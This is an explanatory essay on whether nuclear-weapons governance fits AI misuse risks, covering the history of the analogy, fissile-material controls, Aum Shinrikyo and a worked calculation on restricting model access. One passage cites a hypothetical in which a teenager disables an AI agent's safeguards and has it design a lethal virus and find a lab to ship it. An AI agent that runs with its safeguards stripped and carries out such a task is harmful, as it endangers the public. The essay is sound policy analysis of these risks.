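# AI-enabled biological and cyber threats compared with nuclear weapons: what the analogy gets right and wrong for governing access to AI

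## What do people mean when they compare AI to nuclear weapons?

Comparisons between artificial intelligence (AI) and nuclear weapons are a standard part of the debate over how to govern AI. Scientists, company heads and officials use them to convey how much harm advanced AI could do, and to argue for licensing developers, controlling exports of AI chips, limiting who may use the strongest systems, and direct state control. Analysts have also likened AI to electricity, the Industrial Revolution, contact with extraterrestrials and some fifty other things, but the nuclear analogy appears to have prevailed over the others, according to *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026). Much of the fear behind the analogy concerns misuse, and two recurring examples are using AI to make a biological weapon and using it to attack the computer systems that a society depends on.

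### Some terms

The comparison concerns general-purpose AI models, which developers train on huge amounts of data and which can write, explain, program and carry out tasks. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable of these at a given time. Some authors also make danger part of the definition. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), for example, follows a usage in which frontier AI means models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risk to public safety. The first definition is better because experiments should determine whether a model is dangerous.

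Training produces a file of numbers called the *model weights*, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model. Most users never have a copy and instead send requests to a developer's servers, where the developer can refuse a request, watch for abuse or close an account. The developer of an *open-weight model* has published the file, so anyone can download, run and alter it, and the developer cannot recall it.

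*Uplift* is the extra ability a person gains from AI beyond what they could do with other available tools, such as a search engine. If a model gives a student a correct laboratory procedure that the student could have found in a textbook in ten minutes, the student gains information but almost no uplift.

People who compare AI to nuclear weapons often switch between comparing it to nuclear technology and comparing it to the weapons themselves. Nuclear technology, like AI, is *dual-use*, meaning it can be used for both beneficial and harmful ends. The physics behind the bomb also drives power stations, but hardly anyone has a good use for a warhead. The two comparisons suggest quite different policies, since governments regulate power stations but don't let private citizens own nuclear bombs at all.

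### Three claims in one comparison

At least three claims travel together under the nuclear label, and a person can hold any one of them without the others.

The claim about *scale* is that AI could do as much harm as nuclear weapons, however that harm comes about. A pandemic started with AI's help, for example, might kill as many people as a nuclear war while having little else in common with one. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, objected that the risk from nuclear weapons was known and quantifiable from early on, after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, whereas they saw no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI. They were writing in June 2023 about much weaker models, so their judgement can't settle the matter now. *Today’s AI Threat*, an essay from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, argues that equating AI with the sudden and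 extreme effects of a nuclear attack invites the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race more dangerous.

The claim about *scarcity* is that governments can keep dangerous AI rare, as they have kept bombs rare. But nuclear weapons require special materials, such as plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which leave traces that inspectors can detect in tiny amounts. Afina and Lewis describe AI as software that companies increasingly design for mass use, and "in that sense, the very opposite of nuclear weapons". The scarcity claim holds better for training frontier models, which takes large numbers of advanced chips, physical objects that come from a concentrated supply chain. Still, Sastry and colleagues, whose work on controlling chips Hatz summarises, concede that chips, unlike uranium, are not radioactive and so are harder to detect, and that the release of trained weights has no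 direct nuclear counterpart.

The claim about *state control* is that something so powerful belongs in the hands of governments. Gibbons sharpens it by comparing the heads of AI companies to the US president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic each make decisions about releasing models, and what other people do with those models could eventually harm millions. This is a fair point about concentrated power, but it doesn't obviously favour the state, because moving a decision from a company to a government can still leave it with one person. The president's sole authority to order a launch worries many Americans and has prompted bills in Congress to limit it.

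These claims need to be kept separate because each supports a different part of an argument for policy. The scale of the possible harm is a reason to restrict access, but it doesn't show that a restriction would work. A restriction needs scarcity, or some substitute for it, to work. Even if it would work, there is still the question of who should run it.

### How the comparison spread

The analogy predates ChatGPT. In 2019, Bill Gates described both AI and nuclear technology as "promising and dangerous," according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. The comparison became common in politics in the spring of 2023, about six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

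The AI industry's best-known nuclear proposal is OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, which Altman and two colleagues published on 22 May 2023. It concerned future systems far more capable than people. They thought the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" for such systems, referring to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which was founded in 1957 to promote peaceful nuclear energy and check that civil nuclear material is not used in weapons. The AI agency would have authority over any project above a threshold of capability or computing power, and could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Companies and open-source projects could develop models below the threshold without licences or audits. The proposal therefore did not cover the industry's existing products, whose risks OpenAI considered comparable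 to those of other internet technologies.

Eight days later, the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were among the signatories of a one-sentence statement. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside risks "such as pandemics and nuclear war". Read strictly, the statement ranks priorities, without claiming that AI resembles a bomb or proposing a policy. But the headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) compared the size of the risks, describing AI's as "on Scale with Nuclear War". Dan Hendrycks, the organisation's director, called for the kind of conversations that nuclear scientists had before anyone built the bomb. Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General Guterres (2023), in *Secretary-General's opening remarks at press briefing on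 Policy Brief on Information Integrity*, told reporters that AI's own developers were declaring it an existential threat "on a par with the risk of nuclear war". Elon Musk rated the risk from AI as significantly higher than that from nuclear weapons, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024).

Guterres also said he would welcome a new UN agency for AI and, as Fortune (2023) reported, suggested the IAEA as a model. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Altman also suggested a domestic AI counterpart to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American nuclear plants. In all of these proposals, the nuclear age serves as an example of restraint.

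By late 2024 officials in Washington were taking a different lesson from it. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), approved by all twelve members of that advisory body, first recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems at least as good as people across all cognitive domains. The original Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Under the new programme, Congress would authorise and fund multiyear contracts between the executive branch and AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the secretary of defense would give the whole supply chain a priority rating. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, visited Oak Ridge, one of the original project's sites, for an event with OpenAI employees and more than a thousand government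 scientists. "We're at the start of a new Manhattan Project," he said, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab* (2025). That November a presidential order, printed in the Federal Register (2025), launched a programme of AI-enabled science called the Genesis Mission and called the effort needed "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project".

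The meaning of the comparison nearly reversed, from a danger that the world should contain together in 2023 to a prize that one country should win first in 2024 and 2025. The role of the state changed too, since the Commission wanted public money and priority for private firms, whereas the government had owned the bomb.

In 2026 the comparison returned in a debate over exports. The US government was moving to let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell its H200 processors to China. Amodei called the idea crazy and said, "It's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" (Bloomberg, *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’*, 2026). His point was about scarcity, but the comparison is loose even on those terms. Chips are an input, so if the parallel holds at all, selling them is more like selling enrichment equipment than a finished warhead. Nvidia's chief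 executive, Jensen Huang, answered that a billion people own the company's graphics processors (GPUs) and that he recommends them to his own family, but "I don’t advocate atomic bombs to anybody" (Tom's Hardware, *Jensen Huang says comparing GPUs to atomic bombs is stupid*). This is a good reply to the idea that a GPU is a weapon, but a weaker one to the narrower worry about a rival state obtaining advanced AI processors.

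Nuclear policy specialists have become more critical of comparing AI to nuclear weapons. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI domestically is harder and more urgent than designing international frameworks for it, and that the same was true of nuclear weapons. The discussion began in 2023 from nearly the opposite view.

### What scholars have got out of it

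Academic writers have mostly handled the analogy more carefully than politicians and executives, and Hatz's review is the fullest account of the academic work. Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, searched two scholarly databases, a preprint server and the open web for English-language works that paired AI with terms such as "arms control", "nonproliferation" and "IAEA". She screened titles, abstracts and introductions, and added further works from reference lists. She included works that dealt mainly with AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain. She excluded those that discussed the analogy without really engaging with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendation for AI, or argued only for extending existing agreements or law to particular AI applications, such as weapons. This left 43 works.

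The filter excludes critics who find the analogy worthless and offer no recommendation. Hatz can therefore show how people have used nuclear history, but not how often it helps.

She sorts the works into four problem areas. One is the *early development* of the bomb, from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the first attempts at control after the war. The lessons drawn from this period are mostly discouraging. Ord concludes from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that even extreme secrecy gains little time, and that developers therefore should not put off safety research until powerful AI is almost ready. Others study the Baruch Plan, the American proposal to hand all dangerous nuclear activities to an international body, which the Soviet Union rejected. Boudreaux and colleagues think the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and they expect rivals to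 see similar AI proposals the same way.

Work on *international security* deals with rivalry, especially between the United States and China. Scholars in this field tend to avoid calling AI as a whole an arms race, because it is a general-purpose technology, not a weapon, but they draw heavily on deterrence theory and the practice of controlling inputs. Stafford and colleagues, for example, combined a model of nuclear rivalry with one of patent races and found that spending on safety can raise the overall risk, because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner.

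On *international institutions*, the IAEA is often proposed as a model. Critics often point out that it has had trouble with enforcement itself, and that software is hard to monitor because it changes quickly and spreads easily. Baker, who studied how states verified nuclear arms control, is more hopeful, provided that inspectors concentrate on hardware and the technical methods are ready in time. The remaining group, on *domestic safety regulation*, has the least to do with weapons. It draws on nuclear power stations, along with aviation, medicines and finance, and yields practical ideas such as incident reporting, liability rules, and a requirement that developers show certain risks stay below a set threshold. Hatz finds this group quite optimistic.

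Her main conclusion is that much of this work does not depend on the two technologies being alike. Authors use the nuclear case as a *conceptual language*, borrowing terms such as deterrence and stability to say precisely how a rivalry over AI would differ from the Cold War. They also use it as a *warning* that a nuclear policy may not work for AI if it succeeded for reasons that are absent there. And they use it to widen the *policy imagination*. Statesmen in the 1940s seriously discussed giving up control of the most powerful weapon in history, which makes it harder to dismiss an equally bold proposal for AI as naive.

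This is a good defence of studying nuclear history but a very weak defence of nuclear-style policy. Hatz herself separates these uses of the analogy from the direct transfer of policy, which would require a much closer likeness. Describing AI rivalry in the vocabulary of deterrence doesn't show that anyone would be deterred. Using the 1940s to imagine policies for AI can make a crash programme to build advanced AI first seem as respectable as an international monopoly over computing power. Even warnings drawn from nuclear history require a closer likeness than the defence suggests. The failure of the 1946 Baruch Plan is relevant to AI only if whatever caused it, such as a rival's fear of permanent inferiority, is present again.

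Whether a nuclear policy would work for AI depends on why it worked for nuclear weapons and whether the same conditions hold for AI. Nuclear treaties and inspections deal with states, so a similar system would fit AI badly if private individuals gain the most from a model. Another condition is whether AI has any ingredient that governments could withhold, as they can withhold enriched uranium, once model weights are easy to copy. If it doesn't, much depends on whether vaccines, software repairs or the threat of punishment can limit an attack that nobody prevented. Someone also has to decide who gets access to which capabilities. That could be a company, a regulator or a defence ministry, and the question arose in practice in the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

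## Why has no individual ever built a nuclear weapon?

Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and each built them through a government programme. No private person or group has made one, although the basic physics has been in textbooks for decades. The reason matters for the comparison with AI, because an AI model mostly supplies knowledge and advice. If a lack of expertise has prevented private individuals and groups from building a bomb, a technology that spreads expertise would weaken that protection.

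### The knowledge got out

In the spring of 1964, the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, which designed nuclear weapons for the US government, began a secret experiment to find out whether a country without the bomb could design one from public information alone. It was called the *Nth Country Experiment*, after analysts' term for the next country to get the bomb. The National Security Archive (2025), which collects declassified documents, has published the surviving records.

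The laboratory gave the task to David Dobson and David Pipkorn, two physicists who had just finished their doctorates. A third, Robert Selden, joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could use anything in the open literature and get unclassified computing help, but they could not use classified material. They communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, so that no one's facial expression could reveal that they were on the right track. They still needed security clearances, because under American law any weapon design they produced would be secret as soon as it existed.

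The laboratory expected the work to take a year, but it took nearly three years and about three person-years of effort. The physicists chose a harder type of bomb than necessary, partly because it was the more interesting problem. They finished their design in December 1966 but never built anything, and the "test" of April 1967 was hypothetical.

It is less certain that the design would have worked than popular accounts suggest. Two Livermore evaluators, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, checked it with computer codes that the physicists did not have. Their results disagreed with the physicists' figures, and they thought that confidence in the expected explosive yield was unwarranted. In *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2012) cited these remarks to argue that there was no evidence of success, and he suspected that the bomb would have yielded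 a few kilotons at most. Documents in the 2025 collection suggest that the design would have worked. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the laboratory's report, told officials that the experiment was a success, and a State Department notice described "a workable nuclear weapons design". Dobson also recalled Frank telling him that the bomb's yield would have been of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima's. These judgements can all be roughly right, since a bomb may explode even if its designers predicted its yield badly. The government still withholds the details that would settle the question.

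When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists would have succeeded, Frank suggested not, and noted that these three ranked in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. He was also sceptical of the popular idea that a few stolen pages could give another country the bomb. Much of the skill involved is *tacit knowledge*, which people learn by doing and which written instructions do not fully convey. So knowledge was a real barrier, but a few talented beginners could largely overcome it at the design stage in three years, for little more than their salaries.

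A court case in 1979 tested the secrecy more publicly. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had prepared an article for the American magazine *The Progressive* on how the hydrogen bomb works. He said he had used only unclassified sources. The government went to court under the Atomic Energy Act, which treats all data on the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons as restricted unless officials release it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because no official has to classify it, and it is restricted no matter who thought of it.

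On 28 March 1979, in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, the federal judge Robert Warren sided with the government. He reasoned that wrongly ruling against the magazine would seriously harm press freedom, but wrongly ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He found ideas in the article that he could not find in public sources. Still, he thought the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb requires a large, sophisticated industry as well as talented scientists. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement," he wrote. He worried instead that a medium-sized country might use the article to avoid dead ends and get its bomb sooner. The Federation of American Scientists, which urged both sides to settle, warned him that similar disputes might arise over other technologies, such as recombinant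 DNA.

The secret became public within the year. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator listing published sources that already revealed it. The Department of Energy classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it anyway, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*. A second letter, by a private citizen named Charles Hansen, was also published. The government then dropped the case, and the magazine ran Morland's article in November. In the 47 years since, no private group has come close to building a hydrogen bomb. This shows how little an individual could do with the information, though the disclosure may still have done harm by saving a government time in developing a bomb.

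### The material did not

The Livermore physicists never had to obtain *fissile material*, the highly enriched uranium or plutonium for a bomb. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs, and separating it from the rest takes an industrial plant. Plutonium occurs in nature only in traces. Producing a useful amount requires irradiating uranium in a reactor and then separating the plutonium from the highly radioactive fuel.

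A nuclear weapon requires only a small amount of fissile material. The IAEA plans its inspections around a *significant quantity*, roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium that is at least 20% uranium-235). For natural uranium, it is ten tonnes. The agency estimates that a state with everything else ready would need seven to ten days to turn plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal into finished metal components, and three to twelve months if it started with low-enriched uranium.

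People often mistake the significant quantity for the minimum amount of material a bomb needs, as *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) explains. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms of plutonium, half the IAEA's figure, because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. The IAEA's figure is partly a budget decision, since adopting the lower one would require the agency to inspect about twice as often when it is already short of money.

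A strong adult could easily carry 8 kilograms of plutonium, but producing it is much harder, as the Manhattan Project shows. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts spending to the end of 1945 at about $1.9 billion in the money of the time. Oak Ridge and Hanford, which mainly made enriched uranium and plutonium, took 84% of it, while Los Alamos, which designed the bombs, took about 4%. According to Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, the project had 125,310 employees at its peak, of whom a couple of thousand at most worked at Los Alamos, and with turnover it probably took about half a million people to make the first bombs.

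The Manhattan Project was unusually expensive because it was the first of its kind and pursued several methods at once in wartime. A later programme could cost much less. Livermore estimated that its imaginary Nth country would need a 200-megawatt reactor and processing plants to produce 50 kilograms of plutonium, or about six significant quantities. According to the estimate, which the National Security Archive reproduces, construction would cost around $60 million (nearly $600 million in today's money). Running the plant would cost another $10 million a year and require several hundred staff and 100 tons of uranium. Many governments and some billionaires could afford this, but a billionaire would also need a country willing to host the plant, which would be difficult to hide.

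A private group might try to steal or buy the material instead, and specialists disagree about how likely that is to succeed. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) reviews both positions. Selden thought a bomb was possible for a terrorist group with great technical skill and "a lot of resources". Peter Zimmerman and Jeffrey Lewis estimated in 2006 that such a project would cost about $5.4 million, including the uranium. That low estimate depends on somebody being willing to sell the material, which supports the case for guarding it. The political scientist John Mueller doubts that terrorists would invest in such a project, and notes that al-Qaeda reportedly set aside only $2,000 to $4,000 for research on weapons of mass destruction, most of it for chemical weapons. Police have recovered a few kilograms at most in the publicly known seizures of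 stolen bomb-grade material since the 1990s.

Analysts who propose governing AI through its chips are looking for this kind of *chokepoint*, a scarce input whose control prevents every later step.

### How governments control it

The first control was a secrecy law that the United States enacted in 1946. It delayed the spread of the bomb less than Washington had hoped. In 1949 an American intelligence report judged that the Soviet Union would most probably have a bomb by mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one within months, as the nuclear policy specialist Carl Robichaud recounts in Asterisk. In the 1950s the United States also began to share civilian reactors with other countries under its Atoms for Peace programme, which gave more of them a start in nuclear technology.

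Governments then tried a bargain, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. States that had already tested nuclear weapons could keep them for the time being, but promised not to pass them on and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, with no deadline. The other members promised never to acquire any and to accept inspections, in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology. The treaty was weak at first because France, China, India, Israel, Pakistan, South Africa, Argentina and Brazil stayed out. It now has 191 members, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026).

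IAEA inspectors check whether states are keeping their promise. A government declares its nuclear material and the sites that hold it, and inspectors compare the declaration with what they find. In 2024 they made more than 3,000 such checks at over 1,300 locations. But a cheating state will not declare everything. In the 1990s it emerged that Iraq had run a covert weapons programme and that Romania and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium. The agency responded with the *Additional Protocol*, a stricter agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. It is voluntary, and by Robichaud's count, 140 states have accepted it.

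Export controls became much stronger after India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. That year supplier countries drew up a "trigger list" of nuclear goods that they would sell only if the buyer let the IAEA inspect them. They also formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on guidelines for sensitive exports and write them into national law. Under these rules, a buyer can get a power reactor fairly easily but has much more trouble getting an enrichment plant.

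These rules keep the bomb from individuals only indirectly. A state that must account for its plutonium to inspectors has a strong reason to keep track of it, and no government wants a private army with a nuclear weapon on its territory.

### Most states chose not to build one

Controls on material explain why individuals have no bombs, but they don't explain nearly as well why most countries have none. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have a nuclear capability by the 1970s. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, had written in 1960 that no country able to build the bomb had yet resisted the temptation. Robichaud argues that such forecasters were wrong because they looked at technical ability and neglected politics. From the 1950s about a dozen countries, including Sweden, Canada and Australia, seriously considered or pursued nuclear weapons, and most of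 them stopped. After 1974 only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea acquired them. South Africa later dismantled its six warheads, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their soil.

Robichaud attributes this restraint to several pressures that reinforced one another. The United States promised to defend allies who did without the bomb, and the Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions within its own bloc. Export controls and inspections made a weapons programme slower and riskier, and a state that persisted faced sanctions or even attack, as when Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Robichaud suspects that the growing norm against acquiring the bomb mattered even more. His ranking is plausible but unproven, because the norm's effect is hard to separate from that of the alliances and threats that developed alongside it. But about two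 dozen countries still keep some ability to build a bomb as a hedge, which suggests that technology is not all that holds them back.

Governments can agree not to build nuclear weapons in return for an ally's protection, but private users of a technology can't make that kind of deal. Diplomats had fewer than two hundred governments to persuade, yet they needed decades to get these commitments, and some of those governments cheated.

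### Where the controls failed

The most damaging failure began with Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked in the 1970s for a Dutch company involved in uranium enrichment. He took home designs for centrifuges, the machines that separate uranium isotopes. He later led Pakistan's enrichment programme, buying parts from European firms whose governments controlled them too loosely. By the late 1980s he and a network of middlemen had started selling the technology to others. Their customers included Iran, North Korea and Libya, and Libya also received weapon designs. In October 2003 American and allied officials intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which renounced its programme that December. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in early 2004.

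The Khan network is the closest thing there has been to a private nuclear supplier, and it shows that people can evade supplier controls for decades. But its founder had the backing of a state laboratory, and his known customers were governments. Even with oil money, and with centrifuges and a weapon design from the network, Libya never produced enriched uranium for a bomb.

Inspections have failed more recently in Iran. The IAEA has had no access to Iran's key nuclear sites since Israel and the United States bombed them in June 2025, and attackers struck nuclear facilities again in the war that began on 28 February 2026, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). In November the agency told its members in a confidential report that it did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant Iran had declared at Isfahan, or whether the plant held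 nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Inspectors had planned to visit the plant on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing started.

The treaty is also in some trouble. Its members meet every five years to review it, and in May 2026 they failed to agree on a final document for the third time in a row. The conference president, Do Hung Viet, called this "disastrous for this regime", although Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) notes that members still expressed general support for the treaty. These failures have made it easier for states to get a bomb, or to keep others unsure of their nuclear status, but none has given a bomb to a private group.

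### What a rich cult could and could not do

The Japanese religious movement Aum Shinrikyo is the closest thing to a test of whether money and determination are enough to build a nuclear weapon without a state. Led by Shoko Asahara, it expected an apocalyptic war and wanted weapons for it. By the early 1990s it had thousands of followers, including some with scientific training, and assets that most estimates put in the hundreds of millions of dollars or more. It pursued nuclear, biological and chemical weapons within a few years, so its results allow a rough comparison of the three.

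Aum Shinrikyo's nuclear effort hardly got started. In 1993 the group bought a remote sheep station in Western Australia, where members looked for uranium. It also sought weapons and expertise in Russia, and investigators later found that a senior member had written down questions about the price of a nuclear warhead. There is no evidence that the group obtained fissile material. Even if it had mined uranium, it had no way to enrich the ore.

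The cult's biological work went further and failed for a different reason. Its members obtained organisms and equipment without an enrichment plant or a friendly government, but they lacked the skill to make a weapon out of them. They spread what they believed to be botulinum toxin, a powerful nerve poison, in and around Tokyo, and in 1993 they released anthrax bacteria from the roof of a building there. Neighbours complained of the smell, but nobody is known to have died. Genetic tests later matched the anthrax to a strain that vets use in vaccines because it does not cause the disease.

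The cult succeeded, at least partly, with chemical weapons. It released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994, killing eight people, and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing more than a dozen and injuring thousands. Both attacks were far smaller than the massacre Asahara intended.

Better advice might have helped Aum with its biological plans, which were held back by a lack of skill, but it could not have helped with its nuclear plans, which were held back by a lack of material. Aum is only one group, and an erratic one whose leaders moved quickly from one scheme to the next, so its experience is suggestive rather than conclusive.

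### Why keeping it from individuals cost so little

Governments could restrict fissile material this strictly because hardly anyone needs it for a private purpose. People wanted electricity and medical treatment from nuclear technology, and licensed institutions provided both. A household can use nuclear power without owning a reactor, and a cancer patient can receive radiation at a hospital with trained and licensed staff.

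Physics also helped, because ordinary power stations can run without bomb-grade uranium and without separating plutonium from their spent fuel, as *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) points out. The United States has therefore been able to pursue agreements with nearly fifty countries in which the partner receives reactor fuel and agrees not to enrich uranium itself. Medicine was a partial exception, because producers long used highly enriched uranium to make the most common isotope for medical scans. But they did so in a handful of licensed reactors, and the main producers have since switched to low-enriched uranium while patients kept access to the scans.

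The restrictions did burden some countries and people. Countries that gave up enrichment depend on foreign suppliers for reactor fuel, and some resent a treaty that lets five states keep nuclear weapons but denies them to everyone else. Morland and his editors could not publish his article for about six months. The ban on owning plutonium made little difference to nearly everyone else, because they had no use for it.

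## What changes when a dangerous technology strengthens individuals?

Writers on technology have worried for decades about weapons that, unlike nuclear bombs, take little more than knowledge to make. If AI supplies that knowledge, controls designed for a few dozen governments may do little to stop people from misusing it.

### From rare materials to knowledge

In his 2000 essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned of "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals". He wrote that nuclear weapons had required rare raw materials and protected information, and that biological and chemical programmes had tended to need large facilities. He expected genetics, nanotechnology and robotics to need none of these. Knowledge alone would be enough to put mass destruction within reach of individuals and small groups.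 He thought self-replication would add to the danger, because an engineered organism can multiply, whereas a bomb explodes only once.

Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* quotes this passage at length but rejects Joy's proposal to give up whole fields of technology. Joy's prediction has only partly held up. The self-replicating nanomachines he worried about do not exist, and Aum Shinrikyo's failures suggest that written knowledge has not been enough in biology. Amodei fears that a machine could also supply the skill, by correcting a beginner's mistakes as they happen, which would make Joy's argument stronger.

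### If bombs had been easy to make

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an extreme version of Joy's worry. In his example, Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, discovers that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a metal object and a battery. Szilard could not persuade many colleagues to avoid the subject without telling them why, which would spread the secret. The US government could ban nuclear physics, but some of the dismissed physicists would guess the reason, and scientists abroad would discover the method themselves. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic scenario, governments would end up confiscating glass and batteries, raiding homes and executing people for possession, after losing many cities.

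The disaster depends on three assumptions as well as on the easy bomb. The first is that police cannot watch people closely enough to prevent almost all serious crime. The second is that states have no reliable way to solve problems that require them all to cooperate. The third is that human motives vary so much that a few people would cause enormous destruction even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom calls these people the "apocalyptic residual" and thinks it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million. The figure is a guess, but the argument holds even if the true figure is much lower. One in a million of the world's population is about 8,000 people, and a few hundred of them with a bomb each could ruin civilisation, though none could do it alone.

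A weapon need not be very easy to make to threaten civilisation if it is destructive enough. Bostrom imagines five semi-skilled people who need a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons. Most cities would probably survive in that world. He expects civilisation would probably be gone within a few years if the same five people could instead spend the year making a germ that killed billions from a single release. This is why people who worry about AI misuse tend to worry most about biology.

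Bostrom leaves open whether there is any such technology to discover. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubted that the world is moving towards easy mass destruction, and also warned against relying too heavily on governance to prevent it. Hanson's warning has some force, because Bostrom's most general remedy is surveillance. Bostrom illustrates how far it could go with a world where everyone wears a tag of cameras and microphones around the neck and software checks the recordings for suspicious behaviour, but he says almost nothing about the drawbacks. His thought experiment about easily made nuclear weapons does show that the world has been safe from private nuclear attack largely because physics happens to make such weapons hard to build. Experiments are needed to find out whether AI makes any weapon nearly as easy to make as the ones he imagines.

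### Motive and ability

Amodei's version of the argument is about people rather than materials. He writes that mass killing requires both motive and ability, which seldom occur together. Someone who could release a plague today probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a disciplined personality and a career to lose. Rare exceptions include the mathematician Theodore Kaczynski, who evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years while sending bombs, and Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher who seems to have been behind the anthrax attacks of 2001. Amodei fears that AI will give a virologist's ability to a "disturbed loner" who would never have got through the training.

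One objection is that many known terrorists are fairly well educated. Amodei answers that this is what one would expect if attacks are difficult, since only capable people would succeed at them. He predicts that many less capable people would join in if the difficulty disappeared, as happens with school shootings. The reasoning is sound, but it also means that his side can't use records of past attackers to show how many people have been held back only by a lack of skill.

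Amodei takes more seriously the objection that violent people may not want to use germs even if they can. A pathogen might infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular victims, and doesn't suit military-style fantasies. Preparing an attack could also take months, and most disturbed people may not have the patience. Amodei calls this "very flimsy protection" because motives change and because organised terrorists, such as the 9/11 hijackers, can be very patient. Still, he would bet against attacks starting as soon as they become widely possible.

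Patience matters less if AI does the work itself. Noahpinion's 2026 blog essay *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* criticises Amodei for picturing AI as an adviser when agents can now carry out long tasks. It describes a teenager who, angry about a romantic rejection, disables an agent's safeguards and tells it to design a lethal virus and find a laboratory that will post him a sample. In this scenario he needs neither skill nor months of effort. But a laboratory must still make a deadly virus for a stranger, so people outside the AI industry would still have a chance to stop him.

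### An illustrative calculation

A simple formula shows why the number of people with access matters so much:

*attacks expected = people with access × share who would try × chance of success*

The following numbers are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose that a billion people use an AI model and that one in ten million of them would attempt a mass-casualty attack in a given year. That makes 100 people, a tenth of what Bostrom's one in a million would imply. If the model is no help and each of them has a 0.01% chance of success, the expected number of attacks is 0.01 a year, or one a century. If a stronger model raises the chance to 1%, the expected number is one a year. Nobody has become more violent, and 99 of the 100 still fail. (The hundredfold jump is deliberately large. Amodei thought that the models of mid-2025 might double or triple the likelihood of success in some areas.)

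Now suppose that only 10,000 people may use the stronger model. If they are no more or less violent than anyone else, we would expect 0.00001 attacks a year from them, or one every 100,000 years. But would-be attackers outside this group return to the 0.01% chance they had without the model.

| Who can use the stronger model | Attacks a year by people with it | Attacks a year by people without it | Total |
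|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| A billion people | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10,000 people | 0.00001 | 0.01 | about 0.01 |

In this example, the restriction reduces the expected number of attacks by 99%. It can remove only the danger that AI added, so it achieves little if the uplift is small.

The calculation also assumes that the 10,000 people with access are a random sample of the population, which is unlikely. Someone who wants the model for an attack has a strong reason to seek a job with access, and Ivins already had such a job. If would-be attackers were a thousand times as common in this group as in the population, there would be one of them on average. With a 1% chance of success, that person would double the total risk. With an expert's chance of, say, 10%, the total would be 0.11 attacks a year, about eleven times the level without the model. Restricting access therefore works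 much better if someone checks who gets it. Bostrom similarly argues that while dangerous biotechnology still requires a particular type of laboratory, screening the staff could delay the danger by a few years.

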